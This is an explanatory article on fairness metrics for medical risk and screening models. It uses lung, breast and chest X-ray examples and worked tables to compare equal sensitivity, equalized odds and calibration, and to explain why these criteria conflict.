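# Fairness metrics in medical risk models, and why equal sensitivity does not guarantee equitable screening outcomes

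## How a medical risk model sorts people, and what each measure of its errors captures

A medical risk model is a formula or trained program that estimates a person's probability of having a disease, or of developing it within a set number of years. Doctors and screening programmes use such models to decide who gets a scan, a biopsy or a preventive drug. A model can work better for some people than for others, so researchers check its performance separately by race, sex, income or another characteristic. They often call the model fair if a chosen statistic is equal across groups. A popular statistic is sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the model flags.

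Screening is equitable when its health benefits and harms are distributed fairly, and equal sensitivity does not guarantee that. *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) found 62 fairness metrics in about a decade of research, only one of which weighs the benefits of a decision against its harms. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) judges fairness by how a policy that uses the model affects people's outcomes, rather than by the model itself, and warns that even an accurate model can make disparities worse. This section therefore begins with what happens to a patient after the model produces a risk estimate.

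### From a risk score to a decision

England's lung cancer screening programme uses two risk models. PLCOm2012, an American formula, estimates a person's probability of lung cancer over the next six years from eleven facts: age, education, body mass index, ethnicity, chronic lung disease, personal history of cancer, family history of cancer, and four details of smoking. The Liverpool Lung Project model (LLPv2) covers five years, and its inputs include asbestos exposure and past pneumonia. Under the national protocol, NHS England's *Targeted screening for lung cancer with low radiation dose computed tomography* (2025), a person qualifies for a scan with a risk of at least 1.51% on PLCOm2012 or at least 2.5% on LLPv2. Each figure is a threshold, the lowest predicted risk at which a person is offered the next step. Someone at 1.6% on PLCOm2012 therefore qualifies, while someone at 1.4% qualifies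 only if they meet the LLPv2 threshold, though the two people's risks hardly differ.

The formula does not determine where the threshold should lie. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that it should come from medical judgement about the consequences of right and wrong decisions. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine advanced operations on women with benign tumours for each one on a woman with cancer. This is reasonable only if the benefit to the woman with cancer is about nine times the harm to a woman without it. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% (nineteen unneeded advanced operations for each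 needed one) to 40% (three unneeded for every two needed).

By the same arithmetic, England's 1.51% threshold means accepting up to about 65 scans of people who would not develop lung cancer in the next six years for each scan of someone who would. That ratio is easier to defend for a low-dose scan than for an operation, because a scan is a much smaller burden. Capacity also seems to affect the choice of threshold. Modelling studies had supported 2.0% for LLPv2, but NHS England chose 2.5%, noting that the lower figure might lead to substantially more scans.

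A programme can also have several thresholds, so that the model can determine how much screening a person gets as well as whether they get any. *Risk-Based vs Annual Breast Cancer Screening*, by Esserman, Fiscalini and colleagues, reports on WISDOM, an American trial that randomly assigned 28,372 women to yearly mammograms or to a schedule based on their predicted risk. On the risk-based schedule, a woman in her forties with a five-year risk below 1.3% could delay screening. Women at average risk had a mammogram every two years, and those in the top 2.5% for their age had one every year. Women with a risk of 6% or more, or with a high-risk gene variant, alternated between a mammogram and an MRI every six months.

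In *Use and impact of risk-based eligibility models*, Mikl, Azizzadeh and Breyer (2026) counted 39 risk models for lung screening alone, most of them conventional statistical formulas. They also reported that eleven European countries used risk-based eligibility in their pilot programmes.

### From invitation to treatment

The score is one step in a long sequence. In England, the programme plans to invite everyone aged 55 to 74 because general practices hold such poor smoking records. People who have ever smoked go on to a lung health check, where staff collect the risk factors and calculate the scores. The programme offers a low-dose CT scan within 56 days to those who reach either threshold, unless something rules it out, such as frailty too severe for curative treatment.

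If the scan shows nothing significant, the person comes back in two years. People with an indeterminate result have repeat scans, usually at three and twelve months, and those with a more worrying result go to a specialist lung clinic. For larger solid nodules, radiologists use a further risk model, the Brock score, which estimates the chance that a nodule is malignant, and they refer the person if that chance reaches 10%. The clinic may then carry out more imaging, a biopsy or an operation, and a team of specialists plans the treatment.

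People can drop out anywhere along this path. They may ignore the invitation, miss the three-month scan, decline the biopsy or turn out to be too ill for surgery, and none of this changes the risk model's error rates. The path also causes harm. NHS England tells staff to warn participants that further investigation carries risks, and that a scan may find a cancer that would never have harmed them, which is called overdiagnosis. The model's error rates don't capture overdiagnosis, because an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a correct detection.

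Screening people at high risk can find cancer early enough to treat it. In 2025, the London hospital trust UCLH reported on 12,773 high-risk people in the SUMMIT study, which it ran with University College London. After their first scan, 261 of them (2%) were diagnosed with lung cancer. Nearly 80% of those diagnosed were at stage 1 or 2, and 90% had surgery or radiotherapy that could cure them. WISDOM gives an idea of how much testing each diagnosis takes. Its participants had 1,972 breast biopsies and 523 cancers, or nearly four biopsies per cancer.

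### Models that select people and models that read the test

PLCOm2012 and the WISDOM model select people for scans, while other models read the scans themselves. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, a commercial AI system scored the mammograms of about half the women from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two radiologists read those with a 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Women below the threshold of 10 still had a mammogram that a radiologist read, whereas people below a selection model's threshold usually get no test.

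Sensitivity therefore refers to different people in the two cases. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found a sensitivity of 80.5% with the AI system and 73.8% with the standard reading by two radiologists. The misses were interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening had not detected and that were diagnosed between rounds or within two years of the last round. Both figures cover only women who had attended screening.

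The same limit applies to the scan in SUMMIT, for which 2 Minute Medicine, a digest of medical research, gives a sensitivity of 97.0%. That figure does not count a Londoner whom the entry criteria excluded and who developed lung cancer a year later. Researchers can learn how many such people a selecting model misses only by following people who never had a scan to see who develops cancer. A programme can have an excellent scan and a poor selecting model, so a claim that "the sensitivity is equal across groups" means little unless it is clear whether it refers to the scan or the model.

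### The error table and the measures built on it

Evaluating either kind of model starts with four counts. True positives are people with the disease whom the model flags, and false negatives are people with the disease whom it misses. False positives are people without the disease whom it flags, and true negatives are people without the disease whom it does not flag. To fill in the counts, researchers need a method of establishing who has the disease, such as a biopsy. They used to call this method the gold standard, but Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, prefers "reference standard" because the method can be wrong.

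Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, work through data on 2,162 men who had a prostate biopsy. The test was PSA density, the blood level of a prostate protein divided by the volume of the gland, and men at or above 0.08 counted as flagged. On the assumption that the biopsies were always right, there were 489 true positives, 10 false negatives, 1,400 false positives and 263 true negatives. Four of the basic measures follow directly:

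- **Sensitivity** is true positives divided by everyone with the disease: 489/499, or 98%. The remaining 2% is the miss rate.
- **Specificity** is true negatives divided by everyone without the disease: 263/1,663, or 16%.
- **False positive rate** is one minus specificity, here 84%.
- **Positive predictive value** is true positives divided by everyone flagged: 489/1,889, or 26%.

Sensitivity, specificity and the false positive rate are all calculated from patients' true condition, which nobody knows on the day of the test. Positive predictive value is the chance that a flagged patient has the disease, so it depends on a result the patient does know.

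Moving the threshold changes these figures a great deal. At a threshold of 0.15, sensitivity in the prostate data falls to 72% and specificity rises to 57%. At 0.05, sensitivity is 99.6% and specificity is 3%. A low enough threshold can achieve almost any sensitivity, but it produces more false positives. This is why Van Calster and colleagues see no sound basis for a rule such as "at least 90% sensitivity". Depending on the prevalence and the specificity, the rule could require very different thresholds, and so very different numbers of false positives for each case found.

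Prevalence, the share of a group that has the disease or will develop it in the period considered, enters positive predictive value directly:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

If the disease is rare, the second term in the denominator dominates, and most flagged people are healthy even when the test is good. Monaghan and colleagues treat sensitivity and specificity as stable features of a test, unaffected by prevalence, though they add that differences between populations can change them in practice.

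Calibration measures how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 2% of the people to whom it assigns a 2% risk get the disease. The crudest check compares the average prediction with the overall frequency of the disease, but a model that assigned everyone the average risk would pass it without distinguishing between people. A model can also rank people well and still be poorly calibrated. In a validation study, ADNEX gave the higher risk to the woman with cancer in 91% of pairs of one woman with cancer and one without. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the ranking and the 91% unchanged, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold for advanced surgery. If a model is poorly calibrated for one group, that group in effect faces a different threshold, even though the stated threshold is the same for everyone. For example, if a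 lung model overstates one group's risk by half, people in that group qualify for a scan at a true risk of about 1%, while everyone else needs about 1.5%.

The number needed to screen is the number of people screened for each case among them. In SUMMIT it was 49. For a model that selects people for screening, it equals one divided by the positive predictive value, if both count cases over the same period. The same phrase often means the number of people screened to prevent one death, which is much larger.

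### Two groups with the same sensitivity and specificity

Some of these measures can differ between groups even when others are equal. In a hypothetical example, a model flags people for a scan in two groups of 10,000. The disease affects 2% of group A and 1% of group B, and the model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with the disease | 200 | 100 |
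| True positives | 180 | 90 |
| False negatives | 20 | 10 |
| People without the disease | 9,800 | 9,900 |
| False positives | 980 | 990 |
| True negatives | 8,820 | 8,910 |
| Positive predictive value | 15.5% | 8.3% |
| False positives per case found | 5.4 | 11 |

The model has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, but a flagged person in B is only about half as likely to have the disease as a flagged person in A, because the disease is less common in B. An audit of sensitivity and specificity alone would miss this difference. The two groups have nearly the same number of false alarms, but B has half as many detected cases. If each false alarm led to a biopsy, B would undergo about 11 needless biopsies for every case found, and A about 5.4.

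A has 20 missed cases and B has 10, so someone who cares most about the number of missed cases could say that A, not B, is the wronged group. There is also no easy fix. Raising the threshold for B would normally reduce its false alarms, but it would also push B's sensitivity below A's. This is an example of a general conflict between the measures that has been proved mathematically.

### What the measures leave out

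Every number in the table above would be the same whether all 90 people with detected disease in group B saw a surgeon within a month or none of them ever did.

Lung cancer screening can detect nearly all cancers yet prevent a much smaller share of deaths. The SUMMIT scan picked up 97% of lung cancers, while the two landmark trials of CT screening, NLST in the United States and NELSON in Europe, reduced deaths from lung cancer by 20% and 24%, as Mikl and colleagues report. The comparison is rough, because the populations differ and some of the deaths in the trials came from cancers that arose after screening had stopped.

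Researchers can also measure outcomes closer to what patients care about. The WISDOM investigators compared rates of cancer at stage IIB or worse, rather than using sensitivity as a main measure. The rate was 30 per 100,000 person-years with risk-based screening and 48 with annual screening. This showed that risk-based screening was no worse by the trial's standard, but not that it was better. They also compared biopsies, which did not fall. Cancer Research UK looks at cancer stage by group, which no error rate can show. It says that where lung screening is under way, 75% of the cancers detected are at an early stage, and the gap in early diagnosis between the most and least deprived people is closing.

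The table below lists each measure with the outcome it relates to and its values for A and B in the invented example. Net benefit, which puts true and false positives on a single scale, is best explained alongside the view of fairness that uses it.

| Measure | Whose experience it describes | Outcome it bears on | What it leaves out | A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | People with the disease | Detection or a missed diagnosis | How severe the found and missed cases are; follow-up, treatment and survival | 90% and 90% |
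| Specificity | People without the disease | Avoiding an unneeded next step | How burdensome that step would have been; everyone with the disease | 90% and 90% |
| False positive rate | People without the disease | Unneeded scans, biopsies and worry | Complications of follow-up; how many cases the group gets in return | 10% and 10% |
| Positive predictive value | People whom the model flags | The chance that follow-up finds disease | People whom the model misses; severity, treatment and survival | 15.5% and 8.3% |
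| Number needed to screen | People who undergo screening | The amount of screening behind each case | The harm of each screen; cases among people not screened; whether finding a case changed its course | 6.4 and 12 |
| Calibration | Everyone with a given predicted risk | Whether a threshold stands for the same real risk in each group | How well the model separates sick from healthy people; everything after the decision | These counts do not determine it |

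Groups A and B have the same false positive rate, but in the next row B's figure is little more than half of A's. Whether the model is unfair to B depends on which of these measures, if any, should be equal for the two groups.

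## The view that a fair model misses the same share of sick people in every group

One view is that sensitivity should be equal across groups, because sick people lose most when a model gets them wrong. If a model finds 90% of the cancers in one group and 70% in another, it is three times as likely to miss someone with cancer in the second group. Fairness researchers call equal sensitivity across groups *equal opportunity*. A stricter criterion, *equalized odds*, also requires equal false positive rates. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced both.

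The model in the invented example meets both criteria for groups A and B. Someone who holds this view would say the model treats them alike, even though its positive predictive value is lower in B.

### Why missed cases come first

A missed cancer is usually the worst mistake a screening programme can make, because it prompts no further tests and the cancer may grow until it causes symptoms, by which time it may be incurable. A false alarm leads to more tests, which will normally show that the person is healthy. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar argument about using AI to decide which patients a doctor sees first. A sick patient whom the model labels healthy has to wait, while a patient with the wrong diagnosis still gets care and the clinician can notice the mistake.

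The case for equal sensitivity is based on need. Two people with the same small tumour need a scan equally, whatever their race or income. If the model misses a larger share of cancers in one person's group, that person is less likely to get the scan despite having the same need.

Because sensitivity does not depend directly on prevalence, it can be equal even when one group has more disease than another. A perfect model always satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds, but it can fail demographic parity, an older criterion that requires a model to flag the same share of every group. In the invented example, a perfect model would flag 2% of group A and 1% of group B. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues therefore do not accept lower prevalence as a justification for missing a larger share of sick Black patients, because those patients are still worse off.

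Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, argue for equalized odds in terms of patient benefit. They assume that a correct decision gives a patient the full benefit, and that a miss and a false alarm each subtract a fixed amount, which may differ between the two. Under equalized odds, the average benefit to sick people is then the same in every group, as is the average benefit to healthy people. The argument holds only if the two amounts are the same in every group. They concede that this simplification ignores errors in the records and differences in how well treatment works.

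### How separate thresholds equalize the error rates

Hardt, Price and Srebro used lending as their example. Borrowers who would repay have a claim to a loan, and equal opportunity means that the same share of them get one in each group. In screening, people who have the disease have a claim to a scan, so equal opportunity means that the same share of them get scanned in each group.

The method leaves the risk score alone and gives each group its own threshold. It is easiest to follow on a graph with the false positive rate along the bottom and sensitivity up the side. For each group, every threshold gives one point. A threshold so high that the model flags nobody gives the point at the bottom left. Lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right, until the model flags everybody at the top right. Each group's points form its own ROC curve, and the closer the curve comes to the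 top left corner, the better the model separates sick people from healthy ones in that group.

To achieve equal opportunity, a developer picks a sensitivity, say 90%, and draws a horizontal line at that height. The point where the line crosses each group's curve gives that group's threshold. Equalized odds is harder because the groups have to be at the same point on the graph, not just at the same height. Separate thresholds are enough if the curves coincide, but no pair of useful thresholds will work if one curve lies entirely above the other.

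Hardt and colleagues get around this by making some decisions at random. Suppose the model were less accurate for group B, so that 90% sensitivity came with a false positive rate of 20% in B but still 10% in A. Using a separate threshold for each group would give equal opportunity. To get equalized odds at the same sensitivity, the developer would have to double A's false positive rate. One way is to ignore the score for one in eight people in A and randomly flag 90% of them. A's sensitivity would stay at 90%, but its false positives would rise from 980 to 1,960, with no benefit to anyone in B.

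Hardt and colleagues accept that an equalized odds model has to do as badly for everyone as it does for the group whose outcomes are hardest to predict. They see this partly as an incentive, since a lender can then raise its profits only by predicting better for that group. Using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, they estimated that a lender would make 99.3% of the maximum profit with one threshold for everyone, 92.8% under equal opportunity and 80.2% under equalized odds.

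The incentive argument is weaker in medicine. When a bank lowers its threshold for a group whose repayments it predicts poorly, the bank pays for the extra bad loans. A hospital that lowers the threshold of a cancer model for a poorly predicted group finds more cancers in that group, but it also sends more of the group's healthy members for scans and biopsies. Those patients bear the physical harm of the procedures, though the hospital may bear some of the expense.

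### What equal sensitivity allows

Equal opportunity does not limit false positives. With the less accurate model, B would have 1,980 false positives for its 90 detected cases, or 22 per detected case, while A would have 5.4. The model would still satisfy equal opportunity, but it would fail equalized odds because the false positive rates are 10% and 20%. Equalized odds only limits the difference between groups, so a model that flags everybody satisfies both criteria, because its sensitivity and false positive rate are 100% in every group.

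How much this matters depends on what happens to people after a false alarm. *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups* (Ganta, Kia and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts which cancer patients at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, will die within 180 days. A positive prediction is meant to prompt the doctor to discuss the patient's values and goals for care. The researchers gave equal opportunity priority over equalized odds because they reasoned that this conversation is unlikely to harm someone who has longer to live, whereas a false negative could deprive a dying patient of important care.

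The model was tested on 43,274 patients, of whom 11% died. The comparison excluded Native American patients because there were fewer than 50.

| Group | Share who died | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Positive predictive value | False positives per true positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian | 9% | 70% | 30% | 19% | 4.3 |
| Black | 15% | 72% | 32% | 28% | 2.6 |
| White | 10% | 70% | 28% | 21% | 3.8 |
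| Other or unknown | 11% | 71% | 28% | 25% | 3.0 |

Before the test, the project's clinical leaders had agreed to accept any ratio between two groups from 0.80 to 1.25. All six pairs of groups passed, with sensitivity ratios from 0.96 to 1.02 and false positive rate ratios from 0.87 to 1.16. When the team tried a stricter range of 0.90 to 1.11, the sensitivity ratios still passed, but the false positive rate for Black patients was too high relative to the rates for White patients and for the "other or unknown" group.

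The wider range is very lenient. A model with 90% sensitivity in one group and 72% in another would pass, since 72/90 is 0.80, even though it would miss 10% of the sick people in the first group and 28% in the second. Ganta and colleagues' sensitivity result did not depend on that leniency, because their four figures were nearly the same. But in every group, the model missed close to three in ten of the patients who died.

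The argument for putting equal opportunity first would be much weaker if a positive prediction led to a lung biopsy instead of a conversation. The false positive rate was four percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients, which comes to about 280 extra false positives among the 6,971 Black patients in the test who survived. Having 280 extra conversations is a small drawback compared with the benefit of finding more of the patients who are dying. But 280 extra biopsies would each carry some risk of bleeding or a collapsed lung, and a check of sensitivity alone would not reveal them. Even conversations carry some risk. Ganta and colleagues worry that if one group has many false alarms, doctors may start to ignore the alerts for that group, and its dying patients would then lose the benefit of equal sensitivity.

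### Underdiagnosis in chest X-rays

In the best-known study of unequal miss rates in medical AI, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained neural networks on three public collections of chest X-rays: 371,858 images from a Boston hospital, 223,648 from Stanford and 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They also trained a network on all three together. Each network used one threshold for all patients. They then measured how often each network's output was "no finding" for patients whose records listed a disease, which is the miss rate for disease of any kind.

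Only the Boston collection recorded race and insurance. There, the network had higher miss rates for female, Black and Hispanic patients, for patients under 20, and for those on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had even higher miss rates. For example, the miss rate was higher for Hispanic women than for white women. Female and younger patients also had the highest miss rates at Stanford and in the combined data. In the NIH data, men and people over 80 had the highest miss rates. The researchers thought this might be due to small samples and the unusual way that hospital selects patients.

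The groups with more missed diagnoses had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence of selective underdiagnosis, because a network that was simply worse at reading some groups' X-rays should make more errors of both kinds.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that a single threshold would produce the same pattern if the groups differed in age and in how common disease was. At Stanford, 7% of the X-rays of White women over 40 were free of disease, compared with 21% for Black women under 40. They also questioned the diagnostic labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports. If doctors had underdiagnosed some groups, the errors would be in both the training data and the test data, and could make an unfair model look fair or a fair model look unfair. Bernhardt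 and colleagues suggested that the study could not settle whether the models were fair.

Later work supports the point about thresholds, at least for race. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models, each for detecting one of 13 findings. In the Boston and Stanford data, taken separately, no model had a statistically significant difference between race groups in how well it ranked X-rays with the finding above those without it. At the shared threshold, however, false positive rates differed significantly between race groups in 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. The median gap between the highest and lowest group was 12 false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding in Boston, and 6 at Stanford.

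In Boston, the group with the fewest false alarms often had the lowest sensitivity. Among patients under 40, median sensitivity was 50% for Hispanic patients and 70% for White patients, and median false positive rates were 13% and 28%. The two groups look like they sit at different points on much the same curve. This is an easy case for Hardt, Price and Srebro's method, because separate thresholds could bring their rates together without randomizing any decisions. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test this, but they found that pretraining on equal numbers of X-rays from each race group left the gap in false positive rates about as large as before. This is evidence against the common assumption that unbalanced training data cause the gap.

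The evidence on sensitivity is less firm. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant race difference in sensitivity within either hospital. Sensitivity may still have differed, because it is calculated only from X-rays with the finding, and the smaller groups may have had few of these. The 2021 results are also less certain than they looked, because Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues based their confidence intervals on five training runs with the same split of the data. The intervals therefore leave out the chance variation in which patients ended up in the test set. Many patients also had several X-rays. When Lotfinia and colleagues assigned race labels to patients at random, a test that treated each X-ray as independent still found a nominally significant gap in false positive rates about half the time.

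Moving thresholds would not be enough to fix the differences by age, because within hospitals, 64 of the 117 models ranked X-rays significantly better for some age groups than for others. A newer kind of model, trained on both images and text, also has large age gaps. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, underdiagnosis rates differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

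### A gap as a reason to investigate

Hardt, Price and Srebro meant their criteria as a way to find problems that need a closer look, not as a full account of fairness. They wrote that meeting the criteria does not prove a model fair and that violating them does not prove it unfair.

Hardt and colleagues had a mathematical reason to be modest about equalized odds. They described two lenders. One lender's score includes something like the language a person speaks at home, which helps to predict repayment only because it reveals the person's group. The other lender's score uses wealth, which affects repayment directly and happens to differ between groups. Most people would object more to the first score, but they constructed a case in which both scores have exactly the same statistical relationship to group and repayment, and so violate equalized odds to the same degree. No test based only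 on scores, outcomes and group membership can tell the two apart, so someone has to find out what each score uses and why.

In medicine, such an investigation can lead to different remedies. The cause may have little to do with race as such. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting separate thresholds for different X-ray views rather than for each race. In other cases, the developers may need better inputs, as with a calculator for urinary infections in young children that originally used race. The problem may also be a rule rather than a model. US eligibility rules for lung screening miss a larger share of lung cancers in Black people, which is a reason to look at how those rules count smoking.

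This version of the view is easier to defend than the claim that equal sensitivity makes a model fair, but it is less useful to a hospital choosing between two models. It also does not help identify a model that serves every group equally badly. A hospital that finds no gap cannot assume there will be none elsewhere. According to Lotfinia and colleagues' summary, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that models corrected to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on new data.

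People who agree that a gap deserves attention can still disagree about the remedy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues want regulators to check for underdiagnosis before they approve a model, but they have serious doubts about separate thresholds for each group. Small groups provide too little data to set a threshold reliably, and people do not always report their race consistently. There could also be many thresholds to set, because the two sexes, five age bands, six racial categories and three types of insurance in the Boston data make 180 combinations. Hardt and colleagues would use separate thresholds only when a developer can no longer improve the model with better data and predictors.

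## The view that the same score should mean the same risk in every group

When groups have separate thresholds, two people at the same risk can get different decisions. If the threshold is 1.5% for one group and 1% for another, a person with a 1.2% risk of lung cancer gets a scan only if they belong to the group with the lower threshold. Some researchers and philosophers consider this unfair. They think a model should be calibrated within each group, so that a given score means the same risk in every group and everyone can face the same threshold.

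*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) traces this idea to the 1960s, when researchers in educational testing compared how test scores related to later outcomes in different groups.

### The case for calibration and a single threshold

Calibration lets doctors and patients take a risk estimate at face value. Suppose an estimate of 10% from ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, meant a real risk of 10% in one ethnic group and 15% in another. A surgeon who knew this would have to correct the estimate for each patient's ethnicity before using it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that a score whose meaning differs between groups gives decision-makers a clear incentive to treat people with the same score differently because of their group.

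The case for a single threshold rests on what a threshold is for. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, sets out the standard calculation, which in medical terms is:

threshold = harm / (harm + benefit)

Here "harm" is how much worse off a healthy person is if the model flags them, and "benefit" is how much better off a sick person is if it flags them. For ADNEX, with a benefit nine times the harm, this gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The formula does not include prevalence, so if the harm and benefit are the same in two groups, the best threshold is also the same, even if one group has far more disease.

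Long argues that when a score means the same risk in every group, a lower threshold for one group treats its false positives as less serious than other people's. A score that overstates the group's risk has the same effect, even if nobody intended it. Long accepts separate thresholds when errors do more harm to one group's members, but the difference in harm justifies them, not a difference in error rates.

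### Why equal predictive values conflict with equal error rates

The dispute between this view and the demand for equal error rates became famous through COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be rearrested. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica correctly reported that, among defendants who were not rearrested, the program had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Defenders of COMPAS replied, also correctly, that a given score corresponded to about the same chance of rearrest in both groups.

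Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how this was possible with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no test. Take a group of N people with prevalence p. It has pN sick members and (1 − p)N healthy ones, so there are sensitivity × pN true positives and false positive rate × (1 − p)N false positives. In terms of positive predictive value (PPV), the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and rearranging gives:

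false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity

The invented groups A and B, with prevalences of 2% and 1%, satisfy the identity. The last column shows what would happen if B kept its sensitivity but had A's PPV.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B with A's PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p / (1 − p) | 0.0204 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| (1 − PPV) / PPV | 5.44 | 11 | 5.44 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
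| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 4.9% |

If a model has the same PPV in two groups with different prevalences, its sensitivity and false positive rate cannot both be equal across the groups unless it produces no false positives. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested, so at any threshold where COMPAS had the same PPV for both groups, its sensitivity or false positive rate had to differ between them.

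Chouldechova notes that equal PPV is not quite the same as calibration. Suppose the threshold is 2% and the scores are accurate in both groups. If most flagged people in one group have risks of 10% to 20%, while most in the other have risks just above 2%, the first group will have a much higher PPV.

When a calibrated score is used with one threshold, the group with the higher prevalence usually has the higher false positive rate. Long claims that this always happens, but A and B can be made into a counterexample. The model could give flagged people a risk of 15.5% in A and 8.3% in B, and everyone else about 0.2% in A and 0.1% in B. These scores are calibrated in both groups, and a shared threshold of 2% produces the same sensitivity and false positive rate in each. This equality depends on the threshold, though. At 10%, the model would still find 90% of the cases in A but none in B.

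### What Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved

Kleinberg and colleagues avoided the dependence on a threshold by looking at average scores. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- Sick people have the same average score in both groups.
- Healthy people have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a model can meet all three only if the groups have the same prevalence or the model predicts perfectly.

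The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of sick people. For example, 100 people with a score of 2% have scores that sum to 2, and on average two of them are sick. Let x be the average score of healthy people and y the average score of sick people, and assume that both are the same in A and B. Then:

- in group A, 9,800x + 200y = 200
- in group B, 9,900x + 100y = 100

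The first equation gives x = 0.0204 × (1 − y), and the second gives x = 0.0101 × (1 − y). Both can be true only if y is 1 and x is 0, so every sick person must have a score of 100% and every healthy person a score of 0%. If the groups had the same prevalence, the two equations would be the same and would have many other solutions. The simplest is to give everyone the average risk, which satisfies all three conditions but does not help decide whom to screen.

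A second theorem shows that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to perfect or the groups have close to the same prevalence. The results apply to any way of assigning risks, including a doctor's judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any imperfect test for carriers must either misstate the risk for at least one sex, or give the healthy people or the carriers of one sex a higher average risk than those of the other. They do not recommend which condition to give up.

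### Scarce treatments and decisions about one patient

In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) show how large the conflict can be, using a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Half of those who test positive have the condition in a group with 20% prevalence, compared with about 63% in a group with 30% prevalence. For positive and negative results to carry the same risks in both groups, the false positive rate in the second group would have to rise from 20% to about 39%.

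Paulus and Kent argue that how much this matters depends on the kind of decision. In what they call a polar decision, everyone wants the same answer. People who need a transplant all want a high place on the waiting list, and if one moves up, another moves down. Similarly, nobody wants a high score on a model that screens families for child abuse. In such cases people's interests compete, and Paulus and Kent think questions of fairness apply.

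In a non-polar decision, the doctor and the patient try to balance benefit and harm for that patient. A woman with an ovarian tumour has no reason to prefer a high or a low score from ADNEX. She wants an accurate estimate, because she may have an unnecessary operation if the score is too high or miss one she needs if it is too low. Equalizing error rates would not serve her if it made the estimate less accurate. Paulus and Kent think a model for such decisions should include race if race helps predict the outcome in ways the other inputs do not capture.

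Screening can have features of both kinds of decision. A scan can harm a person at low risk, so the decision is partly non-polar. But capacity seems to have influenced England's LLPv2 threshold, and for people just below it who might benefit from a scan, the decision looks more like allocating a scarce resource.

### Two arguments against equal error rates

Long's main argument uses the example of a teacher grading papers from two classes. Each paper deserves either an A or a B. Class 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, while class 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in class 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 Bs in class 2, of which 4 are wrong. A B is therefore correct 80% of the time in both classes, but 10% of the papers that deserved an A in class 1 got a B, compared with 40% in class 2.

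A student in class 2 who wrongly got a B might complain that the grading was unfair to the class. Long replies that this student has no reason to wish they had been in class 1, because the teacher would have graded the same paper the same way. Long argues that if unequal false positive rates give nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group, they are not in themselves unfair to anyone.

The numbers in the example are not quite fair to both classes, because an A is correct 18 times out of 20 in class 1 but only 6 times out of 10 in class 2. If an A were correct 90% of the time in both classes, the share of deserving students in class 2 who got a B would rise to about 49%, but Long's reply would still answer the complaint.

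Long also points out that equalizing false positive rates can require perverse changes. Suppose lung cancer is more common among poorer smokers, and the programme uses a calibrated score with one threshold. The poorer group will usually have a higher false positive rate. To equalize the rates, the programme could raise that group's threshold, but poorer smokers would then need a higher risk than richer ones to get a scan. Long allows that false positive rates can matter indirectly, for example because each additional false alarm may do more harm in a community that already has many.

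Long's argument depends on judging a decision by what the doctor could have known when making it. People who favour equal sensitivity look at who turned out to be sick. Their position is stronger in medicine than in the courts, because a tumour may already exist on the day of screening, whereas a future crime does not. But a programme cannot give priority to people with tumours until it knows who they are, and Long's argument is about what it should do before then.

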